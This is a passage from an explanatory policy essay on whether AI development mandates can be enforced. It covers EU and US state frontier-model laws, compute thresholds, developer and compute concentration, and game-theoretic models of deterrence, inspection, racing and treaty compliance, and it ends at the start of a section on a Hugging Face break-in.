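# Can rules on AI development be enforced when many developers work in many countries?

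## What are AI development mandates, and who would have to obey them?

An AI development mandate is a legally binding duty on a developer, meaning an organisation that trains an AI model or substantially modifies one. The duty can range from publishing a document to not training the model at all. Such mandates are only a few years old. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that in 2023 OpenAI was openly calling for the most powerful models to be licensed, and the European Union was reworking its draft AI Act to cover generative models. The EU enacted the Act in 2024. California and New York followed in 2025 with laws on frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and Illinois in 2026.

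The developers these laws address compete with one another and answer to different governments. A rule that binds only some of them may just shift business to the rest. So people who agree that a rule is desirable can still disagree about whether anyone could enforce it.

### Mandates and voluntary commitments

Much of what governments announce as AI safety policy is not a mandate. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, SpaceX, Google,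 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A company that misses either deadline would not be breaking the law.

Trump's June 2026 executive order is similar. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, but they may decline.

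Some arrangements combine binding and voluntary rules. The EU AI Act sets binding duties for developers in broad terms, and a separate Code of Practice, which developers can choose whether to sign, spells out how to meet them. Laws can also follow company practice. CSIS found that the US state bills that passed were modest and mirrored what the industry was already doing, while the most demanding bills failed. Developers' compliance with the present laws may therefore only show that they follow rules they would have followed anyway.

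### From publication to prohibition

The table below orders mandates by how much they require. The entries on EU and state law follow CSIS, and those on federal bills follow *The strongest AI bills yet* by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), which reviews the bills before the US Congress on 4 December 2026.

| What the developer must do | In law in December 2026 | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework or technical documentation | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Massachusetts, Michigan |
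| Report serious incidents | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Massachusetts |
| Assess risks and test models | EU (developers may run their own tests); Illinois (a third party must evaluate); California and New York (outside evaluation optional) | Michigan; the federal FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE bills |
| Get approval before release | No EU or US statute; China requires a security assessment and a filing for many public chatbots | MONITOR (a licence); FRONTIER and SAFE (a government power to block dangerous models) |
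| Keep training or the growth of capabilities within limits | No EU or US statute | SAFE; treaty proposals |
| Not train a given class of model at all | No EU or US statute | Treaty proposals |

Few binding laws in the West go beyond the third row of the table. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's S.B. 1047 would have gone further, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placing duties on the operators of computing clusters. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived the shutdown duty. California legislators added compulsory third-party evaluation to the successor bill, S.B. 53, in July 2025 and then removed it.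 New York also dropped this requirement, but Illinois kept it.

Federal proposals go much further, and none has passed. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, or limit the inputs that go into them. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

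They also claim that licensing under the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Formally this is wrong, because compliance with the June order is voluntary. But ten days after that order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which gives companies some reason to treat its requests as more than requests. Such informal pressure may work well on a company headquartered in the United States, but it is not a mandate, and a court or a new administration could end it quickly.

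### Compute thresholds and open weights

Most of these laws define which models they cover mainly by the amount of computation used in training. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the number of FLOPs measures the computational work that goes into a model, as the law firm Cravath explains. Training compute is the total for the whole training process. (FLOP/s means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.) A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

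For a standard language model the total is easy to approximate: six operations for each parameter, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit of computing capacity, performs at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 3,000 H100s would take a little over three months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 30,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

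The EU has two thresholds for the computing power used to train a model. Above 10^23 FLOP, the developer of a general-purpose AI model (the AI Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks) must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European AI Office can also place individual smaller models in the upper tier. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which includes computing power used for fine-tuning and modification as well as the original training, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*. Developers above that threshold have extra duties if their revenue in the previous year was over $500 million.

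Legislators count the operations used in training as a proxy for what a model can do, which is hard to know before someone has built and tested it. Training compute correlates with performance on benchmarks, and a developer can calculate it in advance. But the proxy is rough. In his veto message for S.B. 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones, and counting operations can't rule that out.

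Open-weight models also make the thresholds harder to apply. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of these models, which include Llama 3.1. The original developer cannot recall the weights, and others can modify them with a small fraction of the original compute. Anyone who modifies them substantially is also a developer, and a mandate may or may not cover that person. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026), a research group that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, described Chinese open-weight models catching up with US frontier models released only months earlier.

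### How many developers there are

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reported at least 324 models above the lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Epoch's full database holds over 3,700 models of all sizes.

Epoch AI lists 33 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the latest from around the middle of 2025, and another 22 that it could not confidently place below it. Only twelve developers produced the 33. Seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu), and the others are France's Mistral and Saudi Arabia's Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models. The list excludes variants built on models already in it, so it gives little indication of how many people are modifying open weights.

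Using Epoch's data as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, California's law applied to two developers.

These counts are uncertain and inconsistent with each other. Epoch's longer list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Many developers do not publish their training compute. Where Epoch lacks details of the hardware or the training data, it infers the figure from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Outsiders therefore often have to guess at a company's training compute to work out whether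 the law binds it.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is likely to grow rapidly, according to forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and over 200 by 2030. Only three were known in May 2026, well below even the cautious projection. Developers may have carried out fewer huge training runs than Epoch expected, but it seems more likely that they have stopped releasing the details outsiders need to estimate training compute. The chips have certainly arrived, as Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months.

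The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows mostly because the largest training runs keep getting larger. Historically, a median of three notable models a year have used more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. Epoch's central projection for 2030 is 11, though its aggressive scenario has 56. A government that raises its threshold as the largest runs grow would probably continue to deal with a handful of companies, while one that leaves it at 10^25 will have hundreds of models to supervise within a few years. Many developers make small or modified models, but far fewer make the largest ones.

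### Where the computing power is

AI chips are even more concentrated than AI developers. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent or so. The Chinese share is less certain than the American one because the estimate relies on customs records, which smugglers try to avoid. Individual sites also differ sharply in capacity. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The United States and China also account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models, as Poleg showed in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* using Epoch's model database.

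Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent them from compute providers, companies that sell access to data centres. This mostly helps enforcers, because it puts a second company in a position to know about a large training run.

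### What enforcement needs

To enforce any mandate, a government has to detect the regulated activity and attribute it to a particular person or company. It also needs power over that party, through territory, assets, customers or supplies, and has to impose consequences serious enough to change what the party does.

How hard a mandate is to enforce depends on what it requires. Anyone can check online whether a developer has published a safety framework, but only an insider or an inspector can find out whether its staff follow it. If a developer doesn't report an incident, the regulator may have no record of it. Limits on training are harder still to enforce because the regulator has to learn of a run before it finishes, which leaves about three months in the example of the 3,000 H100s. If the developer then puts the weights online, punishing it will not undo the release.

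A government can also meet one of the four conditions and fail the next. It may know that a data centre is running at full load but not which tenant is training what. It may know who trained a model but have no power over the company, which has no staff, property or customers in its jurisdiction. Or it may have power over the company but only be able to impose penalties too small to deter it. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). For a company just over the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

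The following sections test each of the four conditions against the evidence. They begin with what a developer stands to lose by obeying, because that depends on what its rivals do.

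## Why would a developer obey a rule that its rivals might break?

A developer spends money or time to obey a rule on AI development, and it may also lose customers to rivals that break the rule. The simplest economic account of compliance leaves out the rivals and describes one company deciding whether a violation is worth the risk of punishment.

### When a penalty deters

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and resources into something else. Call the gain from a violation g, the chance that the authorities catch and punish the violator p, and the penalty F. A violator ends up with g − pF on average, so a company that cares only about the average will obey when

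p × F > g.

The EU AI Act caps fines on large developers of general-purpose AI models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. If it had a 25 per cent chance of being caught and fined that amount, the expected penalty would be €300 million, and the fine would deter only violations worth less than that. If a testing rule delayed a release by a month and the delay cost a tenth of that month's sales, or about €333 million, the company would expect to save about €33 million by skipping the tests.

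A p of 0.25 isn't especially pessimistic. It describes a regulator with an even chance of discovering a violation, and then an even chance of proving it and defending the fine in court. Doubling p would deter gains of up to €600 million. Even if p were 1, this fine would not deter a gain of more than €1.2 billion.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far smaller. The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025) sets that maximum for each violation, with the amount depending on severity. It applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make a prohibited false statement or break their own safety framework. At p = 0.25, the maximum penalty deters gains below $250,000, which a company with $40 billion in annual sales takes in about every three minutes. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according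 to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, but the original figure would have deterred only gains below $2.5 million. Prosecutors may be able to count several violations separately, but they would need 1,200 of them, each at the maximum, to reach $1.2 billion.

Fines are only part of F. A company that breaks the law may also lose customers, government contracts and staff, and under California's law these losses probably matter more than the fine. But no company can pay more than it has, so even a fine large enough to bankrupt a start-up will do little to deter it if it already expects to go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds.

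A developer's response to enforcement also depends on its attitude to risk. Becker showed that raising the penalty deters people who dislike risk more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true for people who like risk. A start-up that has staked everything on one model seems closer to the second group, so extra inspectors would probably affect it more than a higher maximum fine. A profitable incumbent may well respond more to the higher fine.

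### Why a higher fine may not mean fewer violations

Becker treated p, the probability that an offender is caught, as something the government chooses and pays for. In practice, inspectors also respond to circumstances, because they have limited budgets and less reason to inspect companies that they expect to be obeying the law. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that drivers are wrong to treat the chance of meeting a police patrol like the chance of rain, because the police, unlike the weather, adjust to what drivers do.

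His model, which game theorists call an inspection game, applies easily to AI. A regulator pays c to inspect a developer and values catching a violation at b. For simplicity, we assume that an inspection always finds any violation. In each cell below, the developer's payoff comes first.

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | g − F, b − c | g, 0 |
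| Developer complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

Assume also that F is larger than g and b is larger than c. If the regulator always inspects, the developer complies. But then inspecting is a waste of money, so the regulator stops, the developer starts violating, and the regulator has a reason to inspect again. The only stable outcome is one in which both act unpredictably, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent. The developer is indifferent when the inspection rate times F equals g. The regulator is indifferent when the violation rate times b equals c. Therefore

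inspection rate = g/F and violation rate = c/b.

In this model, the equilibrium violation rate does not depend on the size of the fine. Suppose a developer gains €300 million by breaking the rule and is fined €1.2 billion if caught, while an inspection costs the regulator €2 million and catching a violation is worth €20 million to it. The regulator then inspects 25 per cent of the time, and the developer violates the rule 10 per cent of the time. If legislators double the fine, inspections fall to 12.5 per cent and violations stay at 10 per cent. Tsebelis found that rewarding compliance fails for the same reason, because the authorities again inspect less. Violations may fall for a while after a penalty goes up, but they return once the regulator cuts back on inspections.

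In this model, violations fall when inspections become cheaper or the regulator cares more about catching violators. Halving the inspection cost, c, to €1 million halves the violation rate. For AI, c could be high, because checking a training run takes expertise that few governments have. The value the regulator places on catching a violator, b, depends heavily on politics. If b falls below c, the regulator never inspects and every developer violates, however large the fine.

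Fines still matter, because the result holds only when the fine, F, is larger than the gain, g. When F is smaller than g, the developer violates the rule even if it is certain to be caught. California's fine is probably smaller than the gain for any violation that saves a large developer significant time. Raising the fine above g would reduce violations from 100 per cent to c/b.

Compliance also depends heavily on whether the regulator can commit to an inspection rate. Suppose it announces that it will inspect 26 per cent of the time, slightly more than g/F, and everyone believes it. The developer would then lose by violating, so it always complies. A higher fine becomes useful again, because the regulator can get the same compliance with fewer inspections. But an inspector who never finds a violation is an obvious target for budget cuts, and if the developer expects cuts, it will stop believing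 the announcement. A legislature can make the promise more believable by writing an inspection schedule into the law, or by funding inspections through fees on developers.

In the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco objected that the game should be played repeatedly, and another objection was that it needs more than two players. Both objections fit AI regulation well. A regulator that deals with the same dozen companies every year can build a reputation for inspecting, which works rather like a commitment. Those companies watch both the regulator and each other.

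### What competition does to safety

So far the gain from a violation has been fixed, but in a race it depends on how close the rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

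Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

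When μ and the enmity between teams, e, are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity makes two teams completely safe, but five teams still face a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Adding competitors can lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability affects the chance of winning much more than skimping on safety does, only the weak teams skimp. A weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

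More surprisingly, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50 to 67 per cent when teams learn their own capabilities, and it is also 67 per cent when they learn each other's as well. This weakens the case for requiring developers to publish what their AI systems can do. A government could have developers report capabilities to the regulator alone and publish only their precautions, but the model can't show whether this would help, because its teams can't make agreements or respond to each other's precautions.

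A binding minimum safety level would work well in this model if it applied to everyone. If all teams raise their safety levels by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, so the most capable team still wins, with a safer AI. A team that raises its safety level alone becomes less likely to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares one lab slowing down alone with all labs slowing down under a common rule. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Labs that race spend half their compute this way, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff lengthens the period to 69 months and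 lowers the risk to 6 per cent. If only one lab slows to the speed set by that rule, its rivals cut the share of compute they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. That is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

The model also shows why a lab acting alone is so reluctant to wait. With N labs, each counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving early, including a better chance of the commercial prize. It accepts another month's delay only if the month reduces cumulative hazard (roughly, the sum of the monthly risks) by at least

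Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With Gan's numbers this comes to 8.3 percentage points. Labs deciding together would wait for a reduction of 0.25 points.

Mandates that require safety work without limiting speed reduce risk less than one might hope. In Gan's model, when every lab had to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, up from 5 per cent, the labs raced faster, and the risk fell only from 75 to 54 per cent. Adding labs raised the risk, from 53 per cent with two labs to 81 per cent with four. These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's scenario and set the strength of the competition to produce the racing speed he had assumed. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the gap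 in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

In Gan's model, labs work out their best responses. Since 2019, Han and co-authors have instead used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategies earn more. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams must complete a certain number of development steps to win a market. An unsafe team saves the money that a safe team spends on precautions, and it also moves faster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) explains that the chance of a setback or disaster grows with the number of times the winner has skipped safety requirements.

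Suppose the final prize is much larger than what teams earn along the way, and a team that always skips precautions moves v times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability d. Two safe teams split the prize, and so do two unsafe teams, who reach it v times as fast if they avoid disaster. Both teams therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when v(1 − d) is less than 1. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. Safe behaviour spreads only if it earns more on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires v(1 − d) to be less than 1/3.

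When two teams are racing and skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, both are better off if both are safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 per cent. But precautions spread without regulation only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent. Between those levels, teams skip precautions although all of them would prefer that nobody did. *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), an overview of this work, concludes that regulation is needed in this range. The range is wider with more competitors. With five teams, if each possible number of unsafe rivals is given equal weight, precautions don't spread without regulation until the risk reaches about 94 per cent.

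*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that sanctions on all unsafe behaviour reduce it when the risk of disaster is in the middle range, but hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. In the model, punishing unsafe development does harm when that risk is below 33 per cent, because the teams gain more from speed than they lose through disasters. Sanctioning only teams that have broken a voluntary commitment avoids much of this problem. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is a little like such a scheme, except that developers who don't sign it still have duties under the AI Act.

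*To regulate or not* overstates the case against regulating low risks because it assumes that a disaster hurts only the team that took the risk. If a disaster also hurts customers or bystanders, regulation becomes worthwhile at a lower level of risk. The model also requires a regulator to know d far more precisely than any regulator does.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants in a laboratory game have much less at stake than an AI company, but if AI companies behave the same way, regulators should worry about the developers just behind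 the leaders. Compute thresholds that cover only the largest training runs could miss some of these developers.

### Complying if the others comply

Whether a mandate needs heavy penalties depends on what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals were complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would still break the rule, because each developer does better by breaking it no matter what the others do, even though they would all prefer that everyone complied. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a developer prefers to comply if its rivals do and breaks the rule only because it fears they won't.

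*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development as a problem of this general kind and shows how a developer's choice depends on trust. A developer cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Penalties change the payoffs, and fairly modest ones can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The table gives one developer's payoffs in an invented example.

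| What the developer does | Rival complies | Rival violates |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | 10 | 0 |
| Violates, no penalty | 12 | 4 |
| Violates, expected penalty of 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Violates, expected penalty of 5 | 7 | −1 |

Without a penalty, a developer always gains by violating the rule. The gain, Becker's g, is 2 if its rival complies and 4 if the rival violates. An expected penalty of 5 exceeds both, so the developer complies no matter what it believes about its rival. With an expected penalty of 3, it complies only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to comply. The same expected penalty can therefore lead to widespread compliance in one industry and widespread violation in another, depending on what companies expect of each other. A regulator with limited powers can also achieve a lot by showing each developer that the others are obeying.

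Askell and colleagues asked why companies in industries that reward speed, such as pharmaceuticals, don't always race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they found most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made selling unsafe products too expensive. They also compared two American self-regulation schemes, and noted that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator has agreed to monitor it and can impose real sanctions. The comparison supports using trust and penalties together.

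Some people think the most dangerous part of the AI race is an assurance game already, without any penalty. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, considers two sides that can each build superintelligent AI or pause. If both pause, nothing changes. If one builds while the other pauses, the builder gains W with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it loses control of the AI, a disaster costing D. Building against a side that has paused is then a bad bet when

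q > W/(W + D).

If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, pausing is the better choice whenever the risk of disaster is above 10 per cent, provided that the other side pauses too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The post argues that an agreement to pause would then need verification and reassurance more than enforcement.

This is a good reply to people who say that such an agreement is impossible in principle, but it is less reassuring about actual developers because the conclusion depends on what each side believes. A developer that puts q at 1 per cent is in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival, at 20 per cent, is in an assurance game, and the rival can't safely pause. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly found that cooperation between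 two countries becomes more stable when the perceived risks of racing outweigh the advantage of being first, although the countries may still race. Their model assumes that both countries see the risks in the same way. The argument from disaster also has little bearing on ordinary mandates. A company deciding whether to report an incident is thinking about its costs and reputation, so the prisoner's dilemma with a fine is a better model.

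### Why governments keep agreements

Within one country, a regulator can use fines to make breaking a rule less profitable for a developer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is difficult beyond a single country's borders. When governments agree to restrain their developers, there is usually no court that can force a government to pay a penalty for breaking the agreement.

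But they can stop complying in return. Suppose the two players in the table are now governments that choose every month, with no fines. A government that complies gets 10 a month as long as the other does too. If it cheats, it gets 12 a month until the other notices, and then both cheat and get 4 each. If there is a 10 per cent chance each month that the race ends for good, cheating doesn't pay as long as the other side notices within 13 months. If the chance is 30 per cent, the other side has to notice within three months, which is about as long as the training runs in the earlier example. Askell and colleagues likewise argue that very rapid progress makes AI development more like a game played once, in which players have less reason to cooperate.

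Legal scholars and political scientists disagree about how much such threats matter. *On Compliance* (1993), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argues that governments generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, because they negotiated them to suit their interests. When they fail, it is mostly because the treaty is ambiguous, they lack the administrative capacity to carry it out, or the changes take time. The paper says that punishing these failures does little good, and that clearer rules, technical help and open reporting work better.

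George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but thought this was largely because most agreements require little. They called an agreement deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Governments have more to gain from cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishments. A good record of compliance with shallow agreements is therefore very weak evidence about whether governments would keep a deep one.

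If Chayes and Chayes are right about AI, governments should focus on definitions and expertise. Developers and governments could easily break the rules by mistake. Outside analysts can't agree on whether GPT-4.5 exceeded California's compute threshold, and a small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may not realise that the law treats it as a developer. Governments without AI specialists could sign an agreement in good faith and still be unable to tell whether their own companies were complying.

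The reply by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom fits current US state AI laws uncomfortably well, because those laws mostly require what companies were already doing. A limit on training would be what the three call a deep agreement, one that requires parties to act differently than they otherwise would. A developer that obeyed the limit could lose its lead, and its government might want the limit broken for the same reasons the developer does.

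Developers and governments may break rules because they lack the capacity to comply or because they gain from breaking them, and these explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is mainly incapacity, violations should be concentrated among small developers and poorly staffed governments, and training and clearer guidance should reduce them. If it is mainly incentives, the worst violations should come from well-resourced developers and governments that understand the rules and have a lot to gain from breaking them. The first pattern seems more likely for reporting and documentation duties. For limits on frontier training, only a few rich companies and their governments could cheat on a large scale, and incapacity would be a poor excuse for any of them.

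## Do governments enforce AI rules on the developers based in their own countries?

Epoch AI estimates that twelve developers have trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and ten of them are American or Chinese. Their own governments should find it easiest to enforce rules on them, since they can search a developer's offices, question its executives and seize its assets. In the United States, nearly all the binding rules come from the states, and the biggest case so far relies on laws much older than AI. China checks many AI services before the public can use them but leaves most development alone.

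### What the state laws require

California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026. Anyone who releases a new frontier model in the state must publish a report on it. The report covers the model's release date, its intended uses and a way for users to contact the developer, according to National Law Review. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents, and the company must review it every year.

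Even before releasing a model, large developers must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). They must not make materially false statements about those risks or about whether they are following their framework. But each company writes the framework that it can be fined for breaking, so a cautious company has good reason to promise as little as possible.

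New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators brought the two closer in 2026, partly by cutting the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. The laws differ mainly in who enforces them and how. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* notes that New York is setting up an office for this purpose in its Department of Financial Services, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, add that the office can make rules. In California, an early draft let the attorney general define the law's key terms, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

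| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Extra duties for large developers | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
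| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office |

The Illinois law imposes much the same duties as the California and New York laws, but also requires third-party evaluation. That requirement could matter more than the size of the fines, because California and New York rely heavily on what developers choose to tell them.

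Members of the public in California can also report incidents, and the state's law protects employees who report dangers. CSIS found such whistleblower protections in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in New York's. Outsiders will struggle to check whether a company has reported a particular incident, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

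### Who checks the developers' claims

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains most fully how S.B. 53 is supposed to work. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The report defends this approach as a way to learn about risks before writing stricter rules, since acting too early could lock in bad policy and acting too late could leave the public exposed.

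Verification is weaker so far. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, because quarterly reports might then be far too slow. California still has to decide some basic matters, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials should look at first.

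Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is harsher, finding that the law, SB 53, creates no dedicated regulator and no power to prohibit deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes a warning from the expert report that inspired the law: "transparency alone is insufficient." The expert report used the tobacco industry as its example of companies distorting what the public knows.

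On the other side, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises the law for leaving room to experiment, and AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point when the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments reasonably support modest duties, but a state still needs specialists to check whether companies are carrying out those duties, and the frontier companies want to hire the same people. One writer of the Carnegie report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

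No penalty under S.B. 53 had become public by early December 2026, but there had been at least one specific accusation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyberattack capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. If a company can settle such a dispute by explaining what it meant, the duty to follow its own framework will do little to constrain it.

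### The Hugging Face break-in

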